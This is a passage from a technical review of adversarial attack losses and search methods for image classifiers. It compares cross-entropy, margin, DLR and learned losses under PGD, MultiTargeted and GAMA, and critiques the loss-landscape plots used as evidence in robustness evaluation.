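AdvInterp, FeaScatter and Bilateral all train with label smoothing, which means that the training target gives the true class less than the full probability and shares the rest among the other classes. Ma and colleagues suggest that this pushes the wrong-class logits towards a common value and flattens their gradients, leaving the true-class term dominant. To test this, they trained the same type of network with and without smoothing:

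| Training | PGD, no smoothing | PGD, smoothing | MD, no smoothing | MD, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 10.86% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 45.32% | 51.15% | 44.70% | 44.54% |

Smoothing seems to add 5.83 points of robustness to adversarial training under PGD, but it adds none under MD. The gradient imbalance ratio also rose with smoothing.

The experiment shows that smoothing can mislead a PGD evaluation, but it doesn't show that imbalance is the only reason. PGD used CE here, and smoothing also discourages large logit differences, which makes CE's inconsistency worse. That could account for some of the 5.83 points. This explanation doesn't fit the three published defences, where PGD with the margin loss did no better than PGD with CE.

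Ma and colleagues offer conjectures about the other three affected defences, but no similar experiment. MMA and Sense stop perturbing a training image at a set point, which may also even out the wrong classes, and JARN-AT1 constrains the input gradients directly.

### When the leading rival class changes

Another weakness of the margin loss is that, with three or more classes, its gradient jumps when a different wrong class becomes the highest-scoring one. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) shows how this can trap an attack even on a linear classifier.

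Here is a numerical version of their example. Let δ be the change to a single input, limited to the range from −1 to 1, and let the margins of the two rival classes be

- m_1 = −0.5 + 0.4δ
- m_2 = −0.6 − 0.8δ

| δ | m_1 | m_2 | Margin loss | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.966 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.768 |
| 1 | −0.1 | −1.4 | −0.1 | 0.766 |

Class 1 is the leading rival at the clean input, so a margin attack that starts there moves right. It stops at δ = 1, where class 1 still scores just below the true class. Class 2 overtakes the true class on the left, but to get there the attack would have to pass the kink at δ = −0.083, where the two rivals tie. The CE gradient includes both rivals, and the steeper slope of m_2 sends the CE attack left to the adversarial point. Both losses have an adversarial maximiser in this example, but CE is easier to maximise.

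This could help to explain why CE beat the margin loss on a few models in Yu and Xu's comparison.

The MultiTargeted attack avoids the kink by running PGD separately for each rival class, as does Robey and colleagues' later BETA attack. In the example, the run for class 1 fails and the run for class 2 succeeds, wherever they start.

Gowal and colleagues prove that, on a linear model with C classes and a convex perturbation ball, MultiTargeted always finds an optimal attack in C − 1 runs. On such a model each m_i is linear, so any local maximum over the ball is also the global maximum, and the largest overall margin is the maximum of one of the m_i. The ordinary margin is the largest of several linear functions, which makes it convex, so gradient ascent on it can stop at a local maximum that is not the global one. The guarantee also covers any network that is exactly linear throughout the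 ball.

To see how often the kink matters, they drew a million random linear classifiers with one input and three classes. Among the cases where an attack was possible, ordinary PGD with two random starts succeeded 96.16% of the time. It always succeeded when both wrong classes were reachable, but only 92.39% of the time when just one was. The problem should therefore be worse on robust models, where the attacker can reach fewer classes.

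Deep networks are not exactly linear, so the theorem doesn't guarantee success on them. Gowal and colleagues compared the attacks on published models, giving each attack the same number of gradient computations. They tuned ordinary PGD's settings, including its loss and optimiser, for each model but kept MultiTargeted's settings fixed.

| Model | Gradients per image | Tuned PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
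| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 180,000 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 180,000 | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 1,800,000 | 88.21% | 88.43% |

MultiTargeted finds more adversarial examples than PGD on the two CIFAR-10 models, and a lack of computation can't explain the difference. PGD does slightly better on MNIST. Gowal and colleagues found that the MNIST model's logits are much less linear around its inputs, so an attacker gains more from extra random starts than from separate targets.

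They also found a case where the kink probably distorted a comparison between defences. On ImageNet, a network with denoising blocks looked more robust than a standard network under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted. To limit computation with 1,000 classes, they targeted only the highest-scoring wrong classes.

Separate runs for each target class don't solve the problem of imbalanced gradients. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the MultiTargeted attack with small steps left the AdvInterp defence with 66.30% accuracy. A version of MD that targets every class reduced it to 37.54%, and APGD with a targeted DLR loss reduced it to 37.53%. This version of MD's advantage over APGD was at most 0.57 points on 15 of the 17 defences.

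In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) try to vary the rival class within a single run. They found that untargeted attacks mostly produce errors within a few pairs of classes, such as cats and dogs. Their loss, Jitter, measures the distance between the rescaled softmax outputs and the true label, and adds random noise to the outputs at each step, which changes the weight of each rival in the gradient. On one model, adding the noise lowered robust accuracy from 18.13% to 7.54%. That model was unusually favourable, since the complete Jitter loss beat the next-best loss by at most 2.3 points on each of the other 18.

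### Attacks that change the loss during the run

A loss that is hard to climb from the clean image may be easy to climb from somewhere else, so an attacker can use one loss to choose the starting point for another. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, do this gradually. Their guided adversarial margin attack (GAMA) maximises

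margin between probabilities + λ · ‖p(x') − p(x)‖²,

where p(x) and p(x') are the probability vectors at the clean image and at the current point. In a run of 100 steps, the weight λ falls from 50 to 0 over the first 25, and the attack then continues with the margin alone. The extra term rewards any change in the output, including higher confidence in the true class, so it is not consistent with the 0-1 loss. Its gradient is

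2 · Σ_i (p_i(x') − p_i(x)) · ∇p_i(x'),

which gives most weight to the classes whose probabilities have already changed most. The search therefore tends to keep going in the direction it has begun, much as it would with momentum. At the clean image itself this gradient is zero, so GAMA starts from a random corner of the ball.

When each attack had 100 steps and one run, GAMA beat the best of ordinary PGD, APGD and the boundary-based attack FAB by 0.31 to 1.04 points on all ten CIFAR-10 models. But the extra term may not account for most of this gain. On a TRADES model, the probability margin alone gave a robust accuracy of 53.94%. Adding the decaying term reduced it to 53.73%, and the full attack, with its random corner start, reduced it to 53.29%. With only ten steps and a constant λ, the term gave no improvement.

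Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, test a simpler change. They run PGD with one standard loss for part of the budget and then continue from the same point with another. Every attack in their main comparison gets 100 steps in total, with a fixed step size of ε/4, no restarts and a start at the clean image. A two-loss attack therefore spends only 50 steps on each loss. Averaging their figures over 15 CIFAR-10 models gives these results:

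| Attack | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| CE | 58.47% |
| DLR | 57.40% |
| Margin | 56.95% |
| Margin, then DLR | 56.94% |
| Margin, then CE | 56.20% |
| CE and margin in separate runs of 50 steps | 56.08% |
| CE, then margin | 55.80% |
| CE, then DLR | 55.76% |

For each model, Antoniou and colleagues also compare a two-loss attack with the better of its two losses used alone. On average, CE followed by the margin lowers robust accuracy by 1.05 points more than the better single loss, and CE followed by DLR lowers it by 1.39 points more. The improvement appears on every model they tested, including six on CIFAR-100 and four on ImageNet. Switching between the margin and DLR gives almost no improvement, probably because the two losses are so similar.

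Most of the benefit comes from trying both losses, not from switching between them in the middle of a run. If the attacker runs CE and the margin loss separately, each for 50 steps from the clean image, and counts an image as broken when either succeeds, the average gain is 0.77 points. Continuing from the CE result adds the other 0.28. The two losses evidently fail on different images.

Antoniou and colleagues suggest that MD may also owe its success to switching losses rather than to correcting an imbalance. With MD's step-size schedule, their three-loss attack beat MD on 13 of the 15 models. But those 15 models include none of the six defences on which MD had gained most. On AdvInterp, MD without its margin stage already reduces robust accuracy to 45.72%. Those runs don't switch losses, so switching can't be the main cause there.

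### How much the final loss contributes

Most of these attacks finish on a margin-type loss. MD uses the margin for its last 80 steps, GAMA uses the margin between probabilities for its last 75, and the best alternating attacks end with the margin or DLR. Consistency with the 0-1 loss may therefore still matter, because an inconsistent loss early in the run does little harm if the final loss can correct the errors it causes.

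Results on the order of the losses support this reply to some extent. Using CE first and then the margin is 0.40 points stronger on average than the reverse order. On AdvInterp, the final margin stage improves MD's result from 45.72% to 45.07%, and reversing MD's two stages weakens the result to 47.08%. Liu and colleagues' SDM attack also starts with CE and then switches to a consistent objective.

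These effects are much smaller than the 27-point gap between MD's first stage and PGD with the margin loss on AdvInterp. Using the margin loss and then CE also beats using the margin loss alone on all 15 models, by 0.75 points on average, although it finishes on an inconsistent loss.

An attack that uses CE first and then the margin loss is 1.15 points stronger on average than one that uses the margin loss alone. Both attacks end with the margin loss, which is already consistent with the 0-1 loss, so the gain must come from a better search. The two-loss attack is also 2.67 points stronger than CE alone, but this gain could come from either a better search or better agreement with the 0-1 loss, because switching to the margin loss both restarts a stalled search and corrects CE's ranking of errors.

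## What pictures of the local loss landscape can show

Success rates often can't show whether an attack loss finds more adversarial examples because it agrees with the 0-1 loss or because it is easier to maximise. Researchers therefore often support their explanation with a loss landscape, a plot of loss values over a line or plane through the space of images. Xia and colleagues based both of their proposed explanations on such plots. But an attack on CIFAR-10 moves through a space of 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value of a 32 × 32 image, so any plot leaves out almost all of that space.

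### Three ways to draw the loss around an image

Xia and colleagues take the plane through the clean image x, the point x_h where the attack using the handcrafted loss ended without success, and the adversarial example x_s found using the searched loss. They run the classifier on a grid of images in this plane and plot each loss as a height.

Their formula clips these images to the valid pixel range but not to the perturbation ball. A point x + α(x_h − x) + β(x_s − x) is always in the ball if α + β is at most 1, because it then lies in the triangle with corners x, x_h and x_s, which are all in the ball. The other half of the square can extend outside the ball. For example, if both attacks brighten a pixel by 8/255, that pixel is 16/255 brighter at the far corner, where α = β = 1. A CE peak in that half may therefore be at an image the attacker is not allowed to use.

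Liu and colleagues, who designed the SDM attack, draw their landscapes from random samples:

1. They add many random perturbations within the allowed budget to a clean image.
2. They use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points spreads most, to give each perturbation two coordinates.
3. They run the classifier on each perturbed image.
4. They interpolate between the results to get a smooth surface.

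For each of six images, one surface shows the probability of the true class, and another shows that probability minus the highest probability among the other classes. PGD succeeds on the three images where the lowest regions of the two surfaces coincide and fails on the three where they lie apart.

These surfaces do not reliably show the loss between the samples. If each pixel changes independently and uniformly by up to 8/255, two random perturbations are typically about 1.42 apart in L2 distance, but their standard deviation along any fixed direction is only about 0.018. PCA picks directions with somewhat more spread, but two neighbours on the map can still be almost as far apart as any two random perturbations, and the smooth slope between them comes from the interpolation.

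We also learn little from random samples about the parts of the ball that attacks reach. Mądry and colleagues found that CE was considerably higher all along the straight line between two maxima found by PGD than at a random point.

A third method uses the gradient at the clean image. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) multiply the sign of the CE gradient by ε to get one unit of the first axis, so moving one unit along it leads to the point that the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) would return. A second direction gives the other axis, and the height is the loss.

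### What one pair of points proves

A picture can prove that CE disagrees with the 0-1 loss around a particular image. It only has to include two points in the ball, a correctly classified one and a misclassified one with a lower CE. The logits that Liu and colleagues published for two such points prove the same thing without a picture. Neither those logits nor a plot of the loss on a plane shows whether the exact maximiser of CE is correctly classified.

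A picture can also prove that a search failed. If the handcrafted loss is higher at x_s than at x_h, the attack stopped at a lower value than it could have reached. For the margin loss, Xia and colleagues' choice of images guarantees this result, because they required a correct prediction at x_h and an error at x_s. The margin is therefore at most zero at x_h and positive at x_s. Every picture of the margin loss drawn under this rule will show a failed search, so we learn nothing new from it.

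If CE is higher at x_h, it ranks the two points wrongly, whereas a higher value at x_s means the search missed a better value. Comparing the two CE values is enough to tell which happened.

### Images and planes chosen after the result

The pictures can't show how often either explanation applies, because Xia and colleagues plotted only images on which the searched loss did better. Comparing two attacks usually also turns up images on which the other attack does better. Liu and colleagues ran 500 steps each of PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack on an adversarially trained ResNet-34. Both attacks broke 54.71% of the CIFAR-10 test images, the Carlini and Wagner attack alone broke another 1.57%, and PGD alone broke another 1.84%. CE, the loss PGD used, would look worse in pictures of the 1.57% and better in pictures of the 1.84%.

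The choice of plane also favours the searched loss. The plane passes through x_s, so the picture always contains an adversarial example and may show a simple slope leading to it. An attacker who doesn't yet know x_s has no reason to search that plane.

Wong2020 is also an unusual model. The new losses gained more on it at 8/255 than on any other unseen model, and it comes from the work that introduced a fast form of adversarial training with a single gradient step from a random start.

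Results from Teymourian and colleagues suggest that the loss bends more around models trained this way. If the loss were exactly linear in the ball, one full step would do as well as many small ones. At ε = 9/255, one of these models had an accuracy of 49.29% under a single-step attack and 41.89% under PGD, a difference of 7.4 points. For a model trained with ten-step PGD, the accuracies were 50.86% and 45.94%, a difference of 4.9 points. The pictures of Wong2020 may therefore show obstacles that are less common around other models.

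### The attack's path can leave the plane

On average, a fixed plane contains only 2/3,072 (about 0.07%) of a random direction's squared length. Xia and colleagues' plane captures more of the failed attack than that, because the attack ends in the plane, at x_h, and also begins there if it doesn't use a random start. But the points in between can lie outside the plane.

Suppose an image has three pixels, ε is 0.03 and PGD takes sign steps of 0.01. The first step brightens all three pixels, giving the perturbation (0.01, 0.01, 0.01). The gradient at the third pixel then changes sign, and the attack ends at (0.03, 0.03, −0.03). A straight line from the clean image to this end point passes through (0.01, 0.01, −0.01), where the third pixel is darker than in the clean image, although the attack's first step brightened it. The plane contains that first step only if x_s happens to supply the missing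 direction.

For the same reason, a smooth slope from x to x_s in the picture doesn't show that PGD could have followed it. That slope depends only on the part of the gradient that lies in the plane. PGD uses the sign of the derivative at every pixel, so its first step can leave the plane and reach a region where the loss has a different shape.

Mądry and colleagues examined the ball by running many attacks instead of plotting the loss on a plane. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. For each image, the final CE values were close together, with no extreme outliers. But the maxima were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. A plot of the loss on a plane through two such maxima therefore shows little about the others.

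They also found that CE falls and then rises along the line between two maxima. So a valley between x_h and x_s in a picture is normal, and it doesn't show that PGD had to cross it, since the attack didn't start from x_h. Some of the adversarial perturbations they found pointed partly against the gradient at the clean image (their inner product with it was negative), so a plot that only follows the gradient forward would miss them.

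### Recording the path instead

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, avoids the choice of a plane by recording the attack at every step. The study uses three small convolutional networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a benchmark of greyscale clothing images in ten classes. One had ordinary training and the other two had adversarial training, with ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. For 3,000 correctly classified images per network, Durgule ran 20 steps of PGD with CE from one random start and recorded the loss, the gradient and the prediction at each step. A separate evaluation on all 10,000 test images used three random starts and gave these accuracies:

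| Training | Clean images | Attack with ε = 0.1 | Attack with ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The mean CE at the end of the attack was 0.388 for one adversarially trained network and 0.440 for the other, but their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 were nearly 60 points apart. Durgule concludes from this that networks with similar loss curves can differ greatly in robustness.

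This comparison mixes two perturbation budgets. Durgule recorded the losses at ε = 0.1, where the robust accuracies are only 2.28 points apart. At that budget, similar losses go with similar robustness, as one would expect if mean loss were informative. A fair test of the claim would need the losses at ε = 0.2.

The gradient measurements support the title better. Durgule computed the cosine similarity between the gradients at successive steps, which is 1 if the direction stays the same and 0 if it turns by a right angle. At the first step, the average was 0.758 for the network trained with ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained with ε = 0.2, which correspond to turns of about 41 and 79 degrees. The gradient is therefore far less stable on the second network, although the two have nearly the same robust accuracy at ε = 0.1. The average of 0.198 also shows how quickly an attack can turn away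 from the direction of a plot drawn along its first gradient.

Durgule finds that the step at which the prediction first becomes wrong separates the networks most clearly. This measure uses the 0-1 loss at every step, so it is closely tied to robust accuracy by construction. At ε = 0.1, it can separate the two adversarially trained networks only slightly, because roughly 85% and 89% of their correctly classified images survive all three runs.

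The study compares models under a single attack loss, so it can't show why one loss beats another.

### Different surfaces, same attack

Xia and colleagues suggest that their losses BS3 and BS5 work well because they look like smooth versions of the 0-1 loss. But the height and steepness of a surface can change without any effect on the attack. Minus the true-class probability, −p_y, gives the same path as CE under PGD with sign steps, because each is an increasing function of the other. Their surfaces look very different:

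| True-class probability | CE | −p_y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | −0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | −0.1 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | −0.01 |

Between the last two rows, CE rises by 2.303 while −p_y rises by only 0.09, so a plot of CE would climb steeply there and a plot of −p_y would look almost flat. In exact arithmetic, PGD takes the same steps on both surfaces, though someone looking only at the plots might expect it to get stuck on the second.

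By the same argument, resembling the 0-1 loss is not enough to help PGD. Feeding the margin into a steep S-shaped function makes the loss look more like a step, but it cannot make the margin attack stronger. In practice, it could make the attack weaker, because the computer may round the tiny gradients on the flat parts to zero.

The contour lines, which join points with equal loss, are more informative. The gradient is perpendicular to them, so PGD can move in different directions on two losses only if their contours differ somewhere. CE and −p_y have the same contours and differ only in the loss values along them. BS3 and BS5 can produce different attacks from CE and the margin loss only if their contours differ, so any explanation of their success should start from that difference.

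Contours can also show how well a loss agrees with the 0-1 loss. For the margin loss, the decision boundary is the contour where the margin is zero. For CE with three or more classes, the boundary generally crosses several contours, so some points just inside the correct region have a higher CE than some misclassified points. Vertical scale doesn't affect Liu and colleagues' comparison of where each surface is lowest, because stretching a surface vertically doesn't move its lowest point.

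Replacing each loss value in a plot with its rank among the plotted values removes differences of scale. CE and −p_y then give identical pictures. However, losses that lead to different attacks can also give identical pictures. Let u and v be the coordinates of the plot and w a third coordinate that is zero everywhere in it. The losses u and u + 5w are equal throughout the plot, but an attack that follows the gradient of the second also moves along w.

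### A bump beside the clean image

Teymourian and colleagues' landscapes concern catastrophic overfitting, a problem that can arise when adversarial training uses FGSM to save computation. The model suddenly loses its resistance to PGD while becoming very accurate against the single-step attack it trains on.

One study plotted the loss around samples from CIFAR-10 and two medical image benchmarks for models with ordinary training, models with catastrophic overfitting and robustly trained models. The plots for ordinary training showed no consistent pattern. For models with catastrophic overfitting, the loss had a bump near the clean image on all three datasets and flattened out farther along the FGSM direction.

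This kind of plot suits the question better than a plane through the end points of two PGD attacks. FGSM moves in a straight line along the first axis, so the plot shows its entire path. Its full-size step can pass over the bump and land where the loss is low again, while PGD's smaller steps can find the errors on the bump.

Test results confirm that the bump isn't limited to a few pictures. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies for a model trained with FGSM and one trained with SORA, Teymourian and colleagues' method, which adjusts the size of the training step to prevent the problem.

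| ε of the attack | FGSM training, single step | FGSM training, PGD | SORA training, single step | SORA training, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17% | 0.19% | 69.41% | 68.97% |
| 5/255 | 91.33% | 0.04% | 63.95% | 62.72% |
| 9/255 | 58.07% | 0.04% | 51.78% | 43.97% |
| 13/255 | 49.33% | 0.07% | 40.40% | 28.45% |

For the model trained with FGSM, increasing the step from 3/255 to 5/255 raises accuracy by 53.16 points. Both steps go in the same direction from the clean image, so for at least 53% of test images the classifier is wrong at the shorter distance and right again at the longer one. For the model trained with SORA, accuracy falls steadily as the step grows.

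The comparison also isolates a failure of the search. Both attacks follow the gradient of CE on the same model, but at 5/255 the model's accuracy is 91.33% under the single-step attack and 0.04% under PGD. R' depends only on the loss and the model, so CE's inconsistency can't explain this difference. We can't infer from this result how much of the gap between CE and better-performing losses comes from the search, because the comparison involves only one loss and a model with an extreme defect.

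Teymourian and colleagues also measure the bending with PertAlign, the cosine similarity between the gradient at the start of a training attack and the gradient at the point the attack reaches. In one training run, PertAlign began to fall around batch 3,775, before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated around batch 3,825. An older measure, GradAlign, compares the gradients at the clean image and at a random point nearby, and is often higher than PertAlign. The loss therefore seems to bend less in random directions than in the direction of an attack, so a plot with random axes can look smoother than the region the attack crosses.

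### What would make a picture evidence

To show why one attack loss finds more adversarial examples than another, a researcher should draw images at random from those on which the two attacks gave different results, including those where only the usually weaker attack succeeded. Even a small random sample would be more informative than a few hand-picked examples. If ten images drawn at random all fitted the same explanation, we could say with 95% confidence that it applied to at least 74% of the group. For Wong2020 alone, the two attacks gave different results on more than 200 images.

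Researchers should also fix the rule for choosing the plane before they see the results. One option is to use the gradient sign at the clean image for one axis and several random directions in turn for the other, and to leave out points outside the ball. Such planes can show how the loss curves near the start of an attack. But on a robust model they would contain few adversarial examples, so they are little use for checking whether a loss ranks errors above correct predictions. A plane for that check has to pass through a known adversarial example, so researchers must guard against bias by choosing the images at random instead.

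Once the images are a fair sample, counting how many show a pattern is more useful than plotting their loss landscapes. Liu and colleagues go partway by reporting the average CE for the 2.24% of test images that SDM broke and PGD missed on the ResNet-34. It was 1.03 at SDM's adversarial examples and 1.19 at PGD's failed points. Counting the images on which each attack reached the higher CE would be more informative.

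## Tests that separate the two explanations

If a search were exact, R'' would equal R', and any difference between two losses would be due to consistency. Real searches are not exact, so separating the two explanations requires cases where they predict different results. The table shows four for CE and the margin loss, which always has an adversarial maximiser if the ball contains an adversarial example.

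| Test | CE trails because it is inconsistent | CE trails because it is harder to climb |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the search for both losses | The margin loss stays ahead | The difference eventually disappears |
| List the images that only the CE attack breaks | There are none | There may be some |
| Compare CE at its failed point with CE at a known adversarial example | Higher at the failed point | Higher at the adversarial example |
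| Enlarge the ball | CE catches up | No clear prediction |

The last row follows because exact CE can miss only at margins up to ln(K − 1), and a larger ball lets the attacker reach larger margins.

### Seven search algorithms for each loss

Croce and Hein ran each of their three losses with seven algorithms, always with 100 iterations and five restarts. Six are versions of PGD, with or without momentum and with steps of ε/10, ε/4 or 2ε, and the seventh is APGD. The PGD version that was most often the best has momentum and steps of ε/4. Averaging the published robust accuracies over all 43 models gives the full grid:

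| Algorithm | CE | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, step ε/10 | 55.2% | 50.8% | 51.6% |
| PGD, step ε/4 | 55.0% | 50.6% | 50.7% |
| PGD, step 2ε | 55.1% | 50.8% | 50.2% |
| PGD with momentum, step ε/10 | 55.1% | 50.7% | 51.4% |
| PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | 54.8% | 50.4% | 50.5% |
| PGD with momentum, step 2ε | 54.7% | 50.3% | 49.5% |
| APGD | 54.0% | 49.5% | 48.5% |

The margin loss beats cross-entropy by 4.3 to 4.5 points with every algorithm. A better search algorithm strengthens both attacks but does not narrow the gap between them, as the consistency explanation predicts.

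However, three models account for most of this lead. One is a CIFAR-10 network that Pang and colleagues trained with a substitute for softmax CE. Against PGD with momentum and steps of ε/4, its robust accuracy is 85.72% when the attack uses CE and 0.53% when it uses the margin loss. The second is Atzmon and colleagues' model, where rounding disables the CE attack. The third is an MNIST model with a robust accuracy of 20.27% under CE and 0% under the margin loss. Without these three, the average lead is only 1.1 to 1.2 points, though it still hardly changes between algorithms.

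CE also beats the margin loss on 17 of the 43 models with this version of PGD. Consistency can't explain those results, because an exact margin attack would break every image that CE breaks. The margin search must have missed adversarial examples that the CE search found.

### Two losses that are equally consistent

Comparing the margin loss with DLR isolates the effect of ease of optimisation, because R − R' is zero for both. DLR's lead of up to 21 points in Croce and Hein's comparison must therefore come from the search. This shows that ease of optimisation can make a much larger difference than the one typically seen between CE and the margin loss.

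The ranking of the margin and DLR losses also depends on the algorithm. On average, the margin loss is 0.8 points ahead with plain PGD and small steps, but 0.9 points behind with APGD. CE's average deficit does not depend on the algorithm in this way, which is some evidence for the consistency explanation.

That point loses much of its force on the model where the margin loss and DLR differ most, one of two networks from the Bilateral defence:

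| Algorithm | CE | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, step ε/10 | 69.63% | 66.49% | 54.84% |
| PGD, step ε/4 | 69.10% | 65.86% | 49.01% |
| PGD, step 2ε | 61.03% | 56.71% | 35.15% |

Larger steps helped both attacks, but DLR's lead over the margin loss grew from 11.65 to 21.56 points, whereas an exact search would have reduced it to zero. So a better search can widen a lead that comes entirely from ease of optimisation, because the easier loss may benefit first. The lead has to disappear only when the search is nearly exact, and this one was far from exact, because AutoAttack lowered the model's robust accuracy to 26.93%. CE's stable deficit across seven algorithms is therefore only weak evidence that CE is inconsistent with the 0-1 loss, especially as all seven follow the sign of the gradient.

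Croce and Hein suggest that PGD with steps of 2ε works as an "informed random search" on defences whose loss landscapes are poorly suited to ordinary gradient methods.

The same reasoning applies to the automatically found losses. On the seven models that Xia and colleagues kept out of their search, AutoAttack's average robust accuracy is 52.88%, 3.20 points below PGD-100 with CE. Replacing CE with the margin loss closes 1.27 points of this gap. The remaining 1.93 points are due to the search, and BS5 closes most of them.

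### Images that only one attack breaks

Overall success rates don't show which images each attack breaks. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on a ResNet-34, 1.84% of the test images were broken by PGD with CE but not by the Carlini and Wagner attack, and the reverse was true for 1.57%. If both searches were exact and CE were only less consistent with the 0-1 loss, the first figure would be zero. Instead, the Carlini and Wagner attack, which uses the consistent loss, failed to find existing adversarial examples for about 184 images.

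Either explanation could account for the other 157 or so images. The higher average CE at PGD's failed points on three other networks favours inconsistency for many of these images. Both explanations can therefore be right about the same pair of attacks, on different images.

This comparison changes more than the loss, because Liu and colleagues describe the Carlini and Wagner attack as minimising the perturbation directly. Their comparison of PGD with APGD comes closer to changing only the search. APGD broke 0.73% of images that PGD missed, while PGD broke less than 0.03% that APGD missed. If APGD also used CE, which the paper does not specify, PGD's search missed at least 0.73% of images that another search could break using the same loss.

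Liu and colleagues' attack, SDM, broke 58.79% of images, and PGD broke 56.55%. The 2.24-point difference equals the share of images that only SDM broke, so PGD broke almost none that SDM missed. A more consistent loss with an exact search would produce this pattern, but SDM's procedure could too, because its first stage is a cross-entropy attack.

### Larger perturbation balls

Xia and colleagues also ran their attacks at 10/255 and 12/255. The table shows average differences in robust accuracy under APGD-100 for six of the seven unseen models. It omits Zhang2020, which has an implausible figure at 12/255. A positive number means the loss named first gives the stronger attack.

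| ε | Margin loss compared with CE | BS5 compared with margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 1.10 points | 1.48 points |
| 10/255 | 0.63 points | 2.02 points |
| 12/255 | −0.15 points | 2.32 points |

The margin loss's lead over cross-entropy (CE) shrinks on all six models as the perturbation ball grows, as the consistency explanation predicts. On Zhang2020, it also shrinks between radii of 8/255 and 10/255.

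Liu and colleagues found a similar trend on a ResNet-34 with standard adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini and Wagner attack was 1.06 points stronger than PGD at 4/255, 0.27 points weaker at 8/255 and 1.46 points weaker at 12/255. On CIFAR-100, it was 2.55 points stronger at 4/255, 0.83 points stronger at 8/255 and 0.68 points weaker at 12/255. Its larger lead at 4/255 on CIFAR-100 also fits, because CE is less reliable with more classes.

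Inconsistency can't fully explain the trend, though, because it can explain why CE catches up with a fully consistent loss but not why CE overtakes it. In the last column of the table, BS5's lead over the margin loss grows by more than half between 8/255 and 12/255. That lead can only come from the search, so some of CE's apparent recovery is probably due to the margin attack missing more adversarial examples in a larger ball.

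### Losses that ignore the true label

BS1, BS2 and BS5 don't use the true label, so they are a good test of whether a strong attack loss has to agree with the 0-1 loss. The core of BS2 and BS5 is minus the largest probability, −max p. This loss can rank a confident error below a correct prediction:

| Logits (true class first) | Prediction | −max p | BS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, −1) | right | −0.705 | 0.389 |
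| (0, 4, −1) | wrong | −0.976 | 0.369 |

The gradient also reverses when the attack succeeds. PGD lowers the largest probability, which belongs to the true class while the prediction is correct. Once another class has the largest probability, PGD lowers that one instead and moves the input back towards the correct side of the decision boundary.

Suppose there are two classes, a positive margin means the point is misclassified, and each step changes the margin by 0.06. If the margin starts at −0.10, it goes to −0.04, then 0.02, and then alternates between those two values, so the point is misclassified after 100 steps. If it starts at −0.16, the attack crosses the boundary one step later, and the point is correctly classified after 100 steps.

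The measured strength of such a loss therefore depends on which point the attack returns:

- If it returns the last point, success depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even.
- If it returns the point with the highest loss, as APGD does in Croce and Hein's published algorithm, it prefers the point closest to a tie. With margins alternating between −0.01 and 0.05, it would return the correctly classified one.
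- If it keeps any adversarial point that it passes, it succeeds in all these cases.

With two classes, −max p is highest exactly on the decision boundary. R' therefore depends on how the classifier breaks ties, which makes it a poor measure of the attack's strength.

Xia and colleagues do not say which point they score. Their label-free losses do about as well as BS3 and BS4, which use the label. That would be surprising if they scored only the last point, so their program probably keeps adversarial points found along the way. The choice matters in practice. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that the PGD implementations in four widely used Python libraries return the last point even if an earlier one was adversarial.

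If an attack counts as successful when any PGD iterate is misclassified, a label-free loss only has to reach the decision boundary once. Until then, −max p equals minus the true-class probability, so PGD with sign steps follows the same path as it does with CE. Using −max p alone would therefore break the same images as CE, and BS2 must do better because of the extra term inside its softmax.

That term changes how much weight the gradient gives to each rival class. The table shows the strongest rival's share of that weight when there are three classes.

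| Logits (true class first) | CE | BS2 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 73% | 73% | 100% |
| (2, 1, 0) | 73% | 76% | 100% |
| (2.0, 1.9, 1.5) | 60% | 89% | 100% |

BS2 weights the rival classes as CE does far from the boundary, but behaves much more like the margin loss close to it. Running CE first and then switching to the margin loss makes a similar change by hand, and that order was among the strongest in Antoniou and colleagues' tests. This shift could explain BS2's success without relying on its consistency, but that is a hypothesis drawn from the formula. A direct test would compare BS2 with a CE attack that switches to the margin loss once the lead falls below a fixed value.

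### Tuning the optimiser separately for each loss

A loss can look weak because the attacker chose settings that suit another loss. Floris, Mura and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* by varying the loss and the optimiser independently and tuning every combination for each model.

The test used the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which looks for the smallest successful perturbation instead of searching a fixed ball. At each iteration, FMN takes a gradient step on the attack loss and adjusts the allowed distance, reducing it if the current point is adversarial and increasing it otherwise. The robust accuracy at 8/255 is the share of images for which FMN found no adversarial example within that distance.

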